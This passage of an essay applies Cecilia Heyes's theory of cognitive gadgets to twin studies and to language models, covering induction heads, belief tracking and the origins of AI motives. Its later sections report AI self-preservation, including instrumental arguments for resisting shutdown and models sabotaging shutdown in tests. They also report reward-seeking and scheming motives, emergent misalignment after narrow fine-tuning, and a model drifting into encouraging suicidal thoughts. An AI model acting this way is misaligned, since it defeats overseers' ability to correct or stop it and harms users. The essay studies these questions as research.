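| Imitation at 2 | 5,206 | 30% |
| Imitation at 2 (actions on objects) | 311 | 45% |
| Mindreading at 3 | 119 | 67% |
| Mindreading at 5 | 1,116 | About 15% |
| Mindreading at 9 | Over 600 | 12% |

The largest of these studies, *Origins of individual differences in imitation* (McEwen, Happé and colleagues, 2007), attributed 30% of the variation in British two-year-olds' imitation to genes, 42% to surroundings that twins shared and 28% to influences unique to each child. These figures imply correlations of 0.72 for identical twins (0.30 + 0.42) and 0.57 for fraternal twins (0.15 + 0.42), a difference of 0.15.

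This is the study that Heyes misreported when she confused it with a 2005 study of mindreading by Claire Hughes and colleagues. Her correction seems to contain another mistake. She wrote that the correlations in the imitation study differed by 0.3, but doubling that difference would give a heritability of 60%. She probably gave the heritability instead of the difference.

The 45% figure comes from a 2007 study by Susan Fenstermacher and Kimberly Saudino. *Variant at serotonin transporter gene predicts increased imitation in toddlers* (Schroeder, Asherson and colleagues, 2016) describes how that study scored imitation. An adult demonstrated sequences of actions with a puppet, a rattle and a birdhouse, and each child could earn up to 16 points for copying the steps and their order. A child could do well by remembering what happened to the birdhouse, without copying how the adult's arms moved.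 The score therefore measures something broader than imitation in Heyes's sense.

Schroeder and colleagues also looked for a gene that might contribute. Among 577 of these toddlers, those with a short version of a DNA segment affecting the serotonin transporter scored about half a point higher on average. They also spontaneously copied the adult's sounds and gestures about 23% more often. Both results need replication, since many reported links between single genes and behaviour have not held up in larger samples. Even if correct, they aren't evidence of an inherited matching device. Other research has linked the same variant to greater sensitivity to social surroundings, which would belong to the temperament in Heyes's starter kit. McEwen and colleagues had likewise cautioned that genes might affect imitation through perception, attention or motivation.

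General mental ability doesn't seem to account for the whole genetic effect. A later analysis of the same 311 pairs found that about 62% of the genetic variation in imitation was independent of the genetic influences on mental development.

The estimates for mindreading vary much more. *Nature, Nurture, and Individual Differences in Early Understanding of Mind* reports correlations of 0.66 for identical and 0.32 for fraternal three-year-old twins, which give a heritability of about two thirds. Most of that genetic influence was independent of verbal ability. Hughes and colleagues (2005), by contrast, found that identical five-year-old twins were no more alike than fraternal ones. They found no genetic influence specific to mindreading, although genes that also affected verbal ability accounted for about 15% of the variation.

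These two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the first study was small. If about half of its 119 pairs were identical, the doubling formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 100%. The tests and the children's ages also differed, and *Genetic contribution to ‘theory of mind’ in adolescence* notes that estimates vary with the stage of development.

The table's data on nine-year-olds come from Ronald, Viding and colleagues (2007), *Individual differences in theory of mind ability in middle childhood*. According to *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, shared environment accounted for 22% of the variation at that age and influences unique to each child for 66%. The 66% includes measurement error as well as real experience, so an unreliable test makes heritability look lower than it is. Del Giudice thinks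 this has happened with mindreading.

### Why heritability settles little

Even precise heritability estimates would not settle whether an ability is an instinct or a gadget, because heritability depends on how much people's surroundings vary as well as on the mechanism. Suppose genetic differences contribute 30 units of variance to an ability and other differences contribute 70, so its heritability is 30%. If better schooling cut the 70 to 35, heritability would rise to 30/65, or 46%, even though the genes and the learning process had not changed.

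Even chess skill, Del Giudice's example, is more heritable than imitation was among the two-year-olds in McEwen's study. Genes can influence how well a person learns to play chess by affecting their patience, memory or interest in games.

Low heritability is just as inconclusive. Nearly everyone is born with two legs because of genes, but most differences in how many legs people have come from accidents and disease. Del Giudice points out that a fully assimilated trait could show the same pattern, because selection would have removed most of the genetic variation. Genes might also specify two behaviours, with the environment determining which one develops. Twins would then differ mainly because of their surroundings, even though neither behaviour had been learned.

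Twin studies therefore can neither refute nor support Heyes's theory. In her précis, she cited the five-year-old twins as evidence that learning plays a powerful role in differences between children. After Del Giudice's criticism, she agreed that twin studies have limited value for separating nature, nurture and culture. By that standard, she should not count the twins as support for her account of mindreading.

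### A continuum with two ends

Heyes answers the charge that this is a false choice by saying that "gadget" and "instinct" are the ends of a continuum. She compares the distinction to the one between life and death, which is useful even though viruses are hard to classify. She places imitation and mindreading near the gadget end, and associative learning and the inborn face bias near the instinct end. She also accepts that assimilation or accommodation could, in principle, move an ability towards the middle.

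Heyes asks her critics for evidence in return. To find out how flour and oven temperature affect a cake, a baker has to vary them and compare the results. Heyes complains that Sperber and others describe ways in which genes and culture might interact without explaining how anyone could tell one way from another. She thinks assuming that every ability lies between instinct and gadget is no better than assuming that every ability is innate.

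Heyes's reply answers much of Sperber's objection, since he also proposed a continuum and allowed that "instinct" and "gadget" could name its ends, but it answers Roige and Carruthers only in part. She is right that "a partly specified learning system" predicts very little until someone says which part is specified. But the experiments with sparrows and flies show that researchers can make such a claim precise and test it.

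Canalised learning is a harder case for Heyes because it separates two questions that she tends to answer together: where a child gets the information that builds an ability, and what kind of selection made the ability work well. Suppose infants watch their own hands because ancestors who did so became better imitators. Each child would still learn from experience which sight goes with which movement, so the training experiments would come out as Heyes predicts. Yet genetic selection would explain why nearly every child gets the right experience. Heyes defines a gadget by its history of selection, but most of her evidence concerns development. Placing abilities on a continuum between instinct and gadget doesn't solve this problem, because the same ability would be near the gadget end if judged by the source of its information and near the instinct end if judged by the kind of selection that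 shaped it.

### What would count as evidence

An evolved learning system should make some links easier to learn than others, in a way that neither past experience nor noticeable cues can explain. Researchers could test this for imitation in infants. Whenever an infant in one group raised their eyebrows or opened their mouth, a screen would show a face making the same movement. For the other group, the screen would show a face making the other movement. Both groups would see the faces equally often and after the same delay.

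If infants use only general learning, both groups should learn equally fast, after allowing for how often they have already seen matching faces at home. If the first group learned much faster than that experience could explain, that would be evidence for a system prepared to link matching movements. More noticeable eyebrows or mouths could not produce this result, for the same reason that a more noticeable taste can't explain the behaviour of Garcia and Koelling's rats.

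A second test would be to stop the training and measure how quickly the matching links return. They should return faster if the system is canalised than if a general learner has to relearn them from the infants' everyday experience.

The equivalent test for mindreading would compare a true rule with an invented one. Children could hear stories about people who look for a lost object where they last saw it, and about the inhabitants of an imaginary planet who look wherever they last ate. The rules are about equally simple, so a general learner with no relevant experience should need about the same number of examples of each. Children have already watched people search for things, which makes the true rule easier, so researchers would have to measure that experience and adjust for it. If children still needed far fewer examples of the true rule, that would suggest an inherited readiness to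 learn about minds, even in children who could not yet pass a false-belief test.

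## Specialised mechanisms that language models learn from text

Nobody can control everything a child sees and hears, so it is hard to tell an inherited readiness to learn from the effects of past experience. This is easier in language models, because their developers choose all the training text, the network's connections start at random values, and researchers can switch off parts of the finished network to see what they do. Any specialised mechanism in such a network must come from its design, its learning rule or its data.

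Heyes defined cognitive gadgets in 2018, before today's chatbots existed. In her précis, she agrees with advocates of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) that general-purpose learning is powerful. But her theory is about the human mind, so asking whether language models acquire gadgets extends it to a new case.

### Four tests

No mechanism in a machine can be distinctively human, but the rest of Heyes's definition gives four tests:

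- Specialisation: the mechanism does one kind of task, so switching it off harms that task much more than others.
- General learning: a rule that works the same way for any subject matter built the mechanism.
- Cultural source: the information that made it specialised came from other people.
- Cultural selection: it works well because better versions attracted more learners.

Almost everything in a pretrained model passes the test of general learning. At each step of pretraining, the network gives every candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word) a score, which it converts into a probability. Training pushes each score up or down in proportion to *y* − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability and *y* is 1 if that token came next and 0 if it didn't. If the correct token had a probability of 0.25, the difference is 0.75 and its score goes up. This difference is a prediction error,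 like the one in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and it takes the same form whether the text is about chess or jealousy.

A cultural source is harder to establish. People wrote nearly all the text, so on a lenient reading everything a model learns is cultural. On a stricter reading, a mechanism is cultural only if it requires something that people pass on, and other data with similar statistics would not do. Human face recognition is not cultural in this stricter sense, since nobody has to pass it on.

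Training is a strong alternative to cultural selection as an explanation for why a language model's mechanisms work well. It improves a mechanism directly, by reducing prediction errors within a single network, so the mechanism can become effective without better versions competing for learners.

### Copying a pattern within a prompt

A language model can often pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its connections, an ability researchers call in-context learning. For example, given "Zorb Mallin waved and Zorb", a good model predicts "Mallin", although the name is invented. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) links this ability to induction heads, which match the current token to similar tokens earlier in the text.

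An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer of the network, and together they work in three steps:

1. The earlier head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Mallin" now carries the information that "Zorb" came before it.
2. At the second "Zorb", the induction head compares the current token with these records and finds a match at "Mallin".
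3. The induction head copies the token at the matching position, which makes "Mallin" a more probable next word.

The comparison gives each position a score *s*. The head's attention to that position is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all positions. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, nearly all the attention goes to the right place:

| Token | Recorded previous token | Score | Share of attention |
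|---|---|---|---|
| Zorb | None | 0 | 0.7% |
| Mallin | Zorb | 5 | 97.4% |
| waved | Mallin | 0 | 0.7% |
| and | waved | 0 | 0.7% |
| Zorb (current) | and | 0 | 0.7% |

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improves sharply. Models with only one attention layer did not show this improvement, since induction heads need information from an earlier attention layer. Switching off induction heads in small models made in-context learning much worse, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

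In the same year, Stephanie Chan and colleagues showed that in-context learning also depends on the training data. They trained networks on sequences of eight images of handwritten characters, each with a label, followed by another image for the network to label. Each character kept its label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising. They then tested the networks on new characters with newly assigned labels, so the networks could work out the answer only from the earlier labelled images in the sequence.

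Networks learned to use the sequence when the training data contained many different characters, most of them rare, and were "bursty", meaning that a character which appeared once in a sequence tended to appear again. Otherwise they relied on memorised labels. When a few characters were very common and most were rare, a network could learn to do both. Ordinary language has these properties. For example, a surname that is rare overall may appear ten times on one page. The network's design also mattered, since recurrent networks, an older type, did not learn to use the sequence when trained on the same data.

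Later work has complicated this account. Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can appear in such networks and then fade with further training, as the networks come to rely on memorised labels instead. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads in 12 language models with heads that compactly encode a task, such as giving a word's opposite. The task-coding heads contributed more to learning from a few examples, especially in larger models, but many had been induction heads earlier in training. Also in 2025, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found that some heads copy token by token while others copy whole words and their meanings. Switching off the token-by-token heads made models paraphrase passages they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

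Copying therefore passes the test of general learning but only partly the test of specialisation, because an induction head performs only one computation but applies it to any subject matter. Copying probably fails the strict test of a cultural source, because bursts and rare items also occur outside culture, for instance when a child sees the same few toys all morning. Cultural selection also isn't needed to explain why copying works well, since copying reduces prediction errors in every network that learns it.

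### False beliefs in written stories

Belief tracking is closer to the gadgets Heyes describes. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested whether exposure to language alone could make a learner sensitive to what other people believe. The researchers wrote 12 new stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket either while he watches or while he is away. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".

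Each story had 16 versions, making 192 passages. The versions varied in whether Sean saw the move, how the last sentence began, and which place came first and last in the passage. Every passage mentioned both places twice, so choosing the more frequent or more recent one would not work. The researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, gave to "box" and "basket".

GPT-3 favoured the correct place in 74.5% of passages, and 613 people were correct 82.7% of the time. What the character Sean had seen also affected people's answers in ways GPT-3's probabilities did not explain. Trott and colleagues concluded that exposure to language may explain part of the human ability but not all of it.

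Both percentages depend on the researchers' choices. They recruited 1,156 people online and excluded nearly half, mostly for failing questions about where the object really was. Among all the recruits who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. This version of GPT-3 had also received extra training in following instructions. When it had to produce the missing word, it was correct 73.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for a large version without the extra training. The model had therefore learned less from predicting text than the main result suggests.

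*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same passages on 41 models whose connection strengths are public. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the best model again reached 74.5%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. These results don't extend to the strongest commercial models, which the researchers left out because developers disclose too little about their training.

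Both people and models were more likely to give the object's original location when the last sentence read "John thinks the book is in the" than when it read "John looks for the book in the". The effect was about as large in people as in the average model. A learner could pick up this pattern from word use alone, because people often say "thinks" when a belief may be wrong. However, what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models.

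### Small changes to the stories

Stronger models do better on standard false-belief stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written tasks as six-year-olds do. In 2023, Tomer Ullman responded to an early version of this work by making small changes to the stories. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it contained chocolate.

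Ullman took such failures as a sign that models pass the standard tests without mindreading. In the 2022 paper, Trott and colleagues set out two more extreme positions. One is that anyone who credits infants and apes with belief tracking because they pass these tests should credit models too. The other is that a language model cannot ascribe beliefs whatever it does, so its success shows that the test is flawed. Ullman's view falls between these because he allows that a test can be valid for people but not for models. Trott and colleagues recommend a range of very different tests. A model would have to respond the same way to closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head, which have little in common except that each stops someone from seeing.

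They also ask whether belief tracking, in people or in models, might be a collection of general processes, which Heyes calls submentalizing in infants and apes. That result would challenge her view that adults' explicit mindreading is something more.

Newer models have narrowed the gap, but the dispute continues. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), leading models match people on many tests of mindreading, but simple changes can still worsen their performance. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, designed a test to block common shortcuts. Two characters paint a cup different colours, an observer sees only one of them do it, and the model must complete a sentence about what colour the observer thinks the cup is. The order of events varies at random, so repeating the last colour fails half the time. Three models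 with about 3 billion parameters were unreliable, three with about 7 billion solved the task, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

### Which parts of a model track beliefs

Steele and colleagues also looked for the parts of their models responsible. The models read texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then completed a sentence about Anna's belief or about the cup itself. The researchers copied a small component of the network's activity on one text into its activity on another and checked whether the answer changed.

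The researchers found that the colour and the point of view depend on different components. One component, called a value slot, holds the colour. Changing it altered answers about reality almost as much as answers about belief, so it isn't specific to beliefs. Two other components, a belief router and a reality router, act at the end of the question and determine whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality. When the researchers removed the belief router from one model, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero.

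If the text says only what a character saw, the model has to infer what the character believes. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced this inference to a "lookback", in which the network retrieves information about the character from earlier in the text when it reaches the question. Steele and colleagues found that changing which painter a character watched changed one model's answer in 99% of cases. Lookbacks resemble how other attention heads copy material from earlier in a prompt, so belief tracking may be partly an elaborate form of copying.

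The routing also seems to serve more than beliefs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion paper, reports that a component fitted to one kind of context, such as a belief, a fiction, a past time or a hypothetical situation, also controls answers about the others. The same machinery separates a flower's colour in a painting from its real colour. In people, the ability to track what a picture shows can exist without the ability to track beliefs, since Nicaraguan homesigners did well on a test about an outdated photograph but failed tests about outdated beliefs. The comparison is limited because the companion paper relies mainly on a 3-billion-parameter model and on beliefs that the text states outright, and models of that size could not reliably infer a belief from what someone saw.

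*Mechanist* (2026) offers evidence for more specialised parts, called "belief heads", in Pythia, a family of openly available models. These heads help the models distinguish between what a speaker believes, what someone else believes and what is true. Blocking the heads made the models worse at these distinctions. The heads formed during pretraining at the same time as the abilities appeared, and another family of models has similar heads.

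Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used a method from brain imaging to test whether language models share mechanisms between mindreading and pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In 20 models, they located the units whose responses differed most between stories that require mindreading and control stories, such as ones about out-of-date photographs. Setting these units to zero, up to 1% of a model's total, harmed mindreading more than removing the least responsive units did. It also harmed pragmatics and the ability to keep track of objects in a text. Performance on general language tests did not clearly decline, but it was uncertain whether pragmatics suffered more than general language. The researchers call their evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive.

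Even a part of a language model that does only one job may not be specialised for reasoning about minds. For example, a neuron that always represents an object's location could help the model follow stories about both false beliefs and lost luggage.

Belief tracking in these models therefore seems specialised for keeping several versions of a situation apart, and it is less clear that it is specialised for minds. It meets the criterion of being acquired by general learning, because the designers built in no concept of a person or a belief. A cultural source is more plausible for belief tracking than for copying, since the training text is full of people's accounts of what others saw, thought and did. However, the experiments do not show which parts of that text matter.

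Controlled training could help show whether language models need explicit talk about minds to learn to predict what misinformed people will do. Researchers could remove all sentences with words such as "think" and "know" from one model's training text, and the same amount of other material from another's. Both models would then complete stories about where a misinformed person will look for something. If they did equally well, accounts of people's actions would be enough. If the first model did much worse, it would resemble the older Nicaraguan signers before they learned signs for thinking.

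The test of cultural selection gives a mixed result. Training explains why the network's mechanism predicts text well. But *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* notes that the text also carries culturally evolved abstractions. If the concept of belief spread among people because it was useful, a model that learns from their text benefits from that selection. Cultural selection would then have improved the material the model learns from, which Heyes calls the grist, while training built the mechanism that processes it, which Heyes calls the mill.

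### What cultural transmission alone can teach

*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compares language models with writing, print and libraries, which are cultural technologies for passing on what people already know. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues think debates about how intelligent the models are overlook this role. On this view, researchers can use models to study what cultural transmission alone can teach. If a model acquires an ability from text, learners can in principle get it from other people's words, but an ability the model doesn't acquire may require direct contact with the world.

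This inference may fail for mindreading because, as Trott and colleagues point out, people might use an inherited mechanism to produce the behaviour that models learn to imitate from text. A model's success would show that the text contains enough information to learn the behaviour, but the text might contain it only because the people who wrote it already had the mechanism.

Yiu and colleagues expected models to be good at imitation and poor at innovation. An earlier version of their paper, *Imitation versus Innovation*, describes a problem in which someone needs to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid goes with coffee, but the pot would protect the person's hand. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object in 85% of such problems and adults in 96%. The models of the time were nearly as good as people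 at saying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing a useful substitute.

Another test used a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets by trying them. Models that received written descriptions of the children's trials struggled to infer the rule. Some cited the researchers' earlier publications as the source of their answers, which shows how hard it is to find a problem new to a model.

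*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) places this contrast in a broader account of technology. It argues that cultural technologies depend on people who can perceive a changing world, revise their ideas and set new goals. In an article from the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik says that four-year-olds are "incredibly good" at thinking of something new and that large models are "terrible" at it.

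That is now out of date as a general claim about large models. In 2023 Google DeepMind described FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems. FunSearch found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any previously known. A cap set is a collection of grid points with no three in a line. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

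These results show that AI can innovate, but not that cultural transmission alone is enough for innovation. In both systems, a separate program tested the language model's suggestions, and the model built on the ones that scored best. The tests provided some of the checking against the truth that Yiu and colleagues thought language models lacked. Solving mathematical problems also differs from finding a use for a plant pot, which depends on the pot's physical properties. The tests with household objects and blickets used models from 2023 or earlier, so researchers would have to repeat them to learn what current models can do.

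### How models inherit from people and from one another

Heyes describes the cultural inheritance of a mechanism as a long series of social interactions that gradually make a child's mind more like the minds around it. In pretraining, nobody answers the model, corrects it or adjusts an explanation to what it has failed to learn. Post-training is somewhat closer to a child's experience because, as Lin explains, people rank the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. But a child also chooses what to look at, asks questions and tries things out.

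GPT-3 was also trained on about 2,000 times as many words as a child hears by the age of ten, according to Trott and colleagues' estimate, so what it learned from text is a poor guide to what a child could learn from conversation. But a larger network might need fewer words, and an adult's cortex has roughly 850 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters.

A system that combined language with its own activity would be more comparable to people than a language model trained only on text. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022) argues that if people need language to develop some of their higher abilities, artificial agents that set their own goals should use it too.

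Models can also inherit mechanisms from other models, sometimes in ways that people cannot. Heyes contrasts ordinary reading lessons with an imaginary "reading chip" implanted in each child's brain, which would make reading inherited more like eye colour. Copying a trained network and continuing to train the copy is similar to implanting the chip, because the copy starts with every mechanism in the original.

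Distillation is more like teaching, because a developer trains a "student" model to match the outputs of a "teacher" model. Suppose the teacher completes "Sean thinks the book is in the" with probabilities of 0.70 for "box", 0.25 for "basket" and 0.05 for everything else. The student learns from all three numbers, whereas ordinary text would supply only the next word. Training reduces −Σ *q* log *p*, where *q* is the teacher's probability for each option and *p* is the student's. This quantity is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The student may still reach the same answers through different internal mechanisms.

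A developer can also train one model, the student, on text that another model wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that such text can transmit more than its visible content. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to favour owls, but generally only if both models had started from the same network. People, by contrast, can learn from a book even though their brains developed independently of its author's.

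Inheritance between models could, in principle, satisfy the test of cultural selection. If models that track beliefs better produced better training data, and developers therefore chose them as teachers more often, their way of tracking beliefs could spread to later models. But developers choose whole models, often for their price or programming skill, so a belief-tracking mechanism might spread only because the model was chosen for something else. Developers also choose deliberately, which makes the process partly design. To show that selection had improved belief tracking, researchers would have to follow families of models, measure how accurately students acquire their teachers' mechanisms, and separate the effect of choosing better teachers from the effect of training each student better.

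## Whether trained models acquire learned dispositions or drives

Cognitive gadgets are abilities, and having an ability doesn't give someone a reason to use it. In Heyes's account, the most basic human motives come largely from genes, through a starter kit that makes infants tolerant of other people and keen on social rewards. She includes morality in her list of gadgets, but her case studies cover how people learn from one another rather than what they want. So evidence that a language model learned to track beliefs from text doesn't show that the same text could give it a motive to deceive people.

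A language model has no innate starter kit, so anything resembling a motive must come from training, or from the model working out how to reach a goal it learned in training. This could be a disposition, a tendency to act a certain way in certain circumstances, such as a person wanting rice for breakfast because of where they grew up. Or it could be a drive, a motive like hunger that persists across many circumstances and doesn't depend on local cultural input.

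Neither "disposition" nor "drive" implies that a model feels anything. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise uses "motivation" only for a pattern in a model's decisions that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result.

### Text, reward or selection

One hypothesis is that models absorb dispositions from text. Their training text describes huge numbers of real and invented people, and to continue a story about a jealous colleague, a model has to predict what a jealous colleague would do. On this view, a model produces the behaviour of whichever character the context suggests and has no lasting motive of its own, so its apparent motives should change with the context.

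Reinforcement learning might instead create general motives, much as natural selection did in animals. Animals whose hunger made them look for food left more offspring. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever internal patterns led to high scores. Varied training should favour general motives, because a narrow habit that suits one task may be useless in the next. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a set of narrow habits could score just as well.

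Rewards depend on behaviour, so motives that lead to the same behaviour earn the same reward. Suppose a coding model is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests. It could do equally well by aiming to pass the tests or by aiming for the reward itself. It could also aim to make paperclips after its release, since it would first have to score well enough for developers to release it.

Developers could tell the last two motives apart by credibly offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that sought reward would accept, while one with plans for after its release would refuse, because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour as somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like the pursuit of good results in training and tests.

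Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, reward during post-training would strengthen dispositions the model had already learned from the pretraining text.

| Hypothesis | If developers change the pretraining text | If they change the reward | In an unfamiliar setting |
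|---|---|---|---|
| Characters absorbed from text | Dispositions change | Little changes unless the context does | The model follows whichever character the setting suggests |
| Drives created by reward | Little changes | Motives change | The same motive persists |
| Selection among characters | The available dispositions change | A different disposition becomes dominant | The model acts as the selected character would |

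### Why many goals favour staying switched on

A system could resist being switched off without having a drive to survive. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some steps, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, would help a system achieve very different goals.

Suppose a system's goal is to catalogue an archive. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but only a 5% chance if someone switches it off on Tuesday. If it chooses whatever makes finishing most likely, it will choose to keep running. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to cure a disease or make paperclips.

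In this argument, the preference follows from the goal and the facts, so it doesn't have to be inherited genetically from ancestors who survived by fearing death or learned culturally from stories about robots that refuse to shut down. The argument applies only to a system that has a goal extending beyond the shutdown, can foresee the shutdown and can do something about it. Even then, other goals can outweigh the preference. If the system values a finished catalogue at 1 and obeying an instruction to stop at 2, resisting is worth 0.9 on average and obeying is worth 2.05.

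Self-preservation of this kind is only a means to an end. If a second system could finish the catalogue just as well, the first would have no reason to keep running, whereas an animal fears death even if another animal could take its place. In tests, some models have sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that researchers dispute whether this shows a motive for self-preservation or a response to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish a task.

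### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a relatively small set of examples) using 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with both correct and incorrect answers. Models trained on incorrect answers in any one subject gave malicious, illegal or unethical answers to a general set of 44 prompts, while models trained on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick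 ways to make money.

Bad car advice contains nothing about robbing banks, so the broader behaviour must have come from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues looked for its source with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into many distinct features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

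Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn such characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these characters because they make bad advice more likely, and the model then shows more of their other behaviour too.

The same effect appeared when the researchers used rewards instead of example answers. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and the model became broadly misaligned. A score contains far too little information to describe a villainous character, so the character probably came from pretraining. This is a kind of poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, in which pretraining takes the place that genes have in Chomsky's version.

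Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of text that such features come from, using four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Strengthening a single feature misaligned up to 62% of one model's answers, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated the features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains and accounts of domination and abuse.

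Fine-tuning models on these pages did not reliably make them misaligned. Even when the researchers edited the pages into answers to questions, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, from a model that answered incoherently 32% of the time. When another AI wrote new questions and answers inspired by the pages, the same model reached 10.4% with far less incoherence. New questions and answers based on random pages produced only 4.0%. Both the subject and the form of the examples therefore mattered.

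Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. This fits their results, but they have not shown that the villain stories created the features. The models' training data is not public, so the researchers used other web pages as a substitute. Researchers could test the link directly by removing such stories before pretraining and checking whether the features still form.

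The wording of a request can change what a model learns from the same answer. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the prompts explicitly asked for that code. Writing insecure code on request suggests an obedient character, while writing it unasked suggests a malicious or careless one. The result is hard to explain if training simply strengthens harmful behaviour, but it is expected if training selects among characters.

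The size of these effects is uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues graded the same answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular artistic tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. A low rate after harmful training may therefore partly reflect the disruption that any unusual training causes.

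Misalignment is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would do on particular questions afterwards. This suggests that the starting model influences where misalignment appears. A single strong drive for harm should have produced more uniform results.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning might also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a model on harmful examples while training it to preserve its usual answers when it plays other characters. If the assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, character selection alone would be enough to explain the change.

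### How firmly a character holds

Researchers can measure and alter some of a trained model's character traits directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to do this with persona vectors. Researchers record the model's internal activity while it shows a trait, such as flattery, and while it does not. They average the activity in each case and subtract the average without the trait from the average with it to get the persona vector. In a simplified example with two activity values instead of thousands, averages of (3, 5) with flattery and (1, 4) without it give the vector (2, 1). Adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activity makes flattery more likely, and subtracting it makes flattery less likely.

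Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for traits including "evil", flattery and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, the same vectors respond to instructions in a prompt and to further training. The "evil" vector can be broken down into features for manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which also respond to examples of them in pretraining text. Prompting and further training can therefore change a model's character through much the same internal mechanisms.

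The ordinary assistant also seems to build on characters from pretraining. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each role. The main dimension along which the roles differed had fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, at one end and roles like consultant and reviewer at the other. The default assistant was near the consultant end. When the researchers ran the same texts through a pretrained-only version of one model, they found nearly identical dimensions.

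Post-training moved the models towards the assistant's end of this range but did not keep them there. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept them close to it, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature made them drift away. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, a model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Restricting its internal activity to the normal range reduced such responses. Because the models' disposition weakens with some topics of conversation, it is very different from a drive like hunger.

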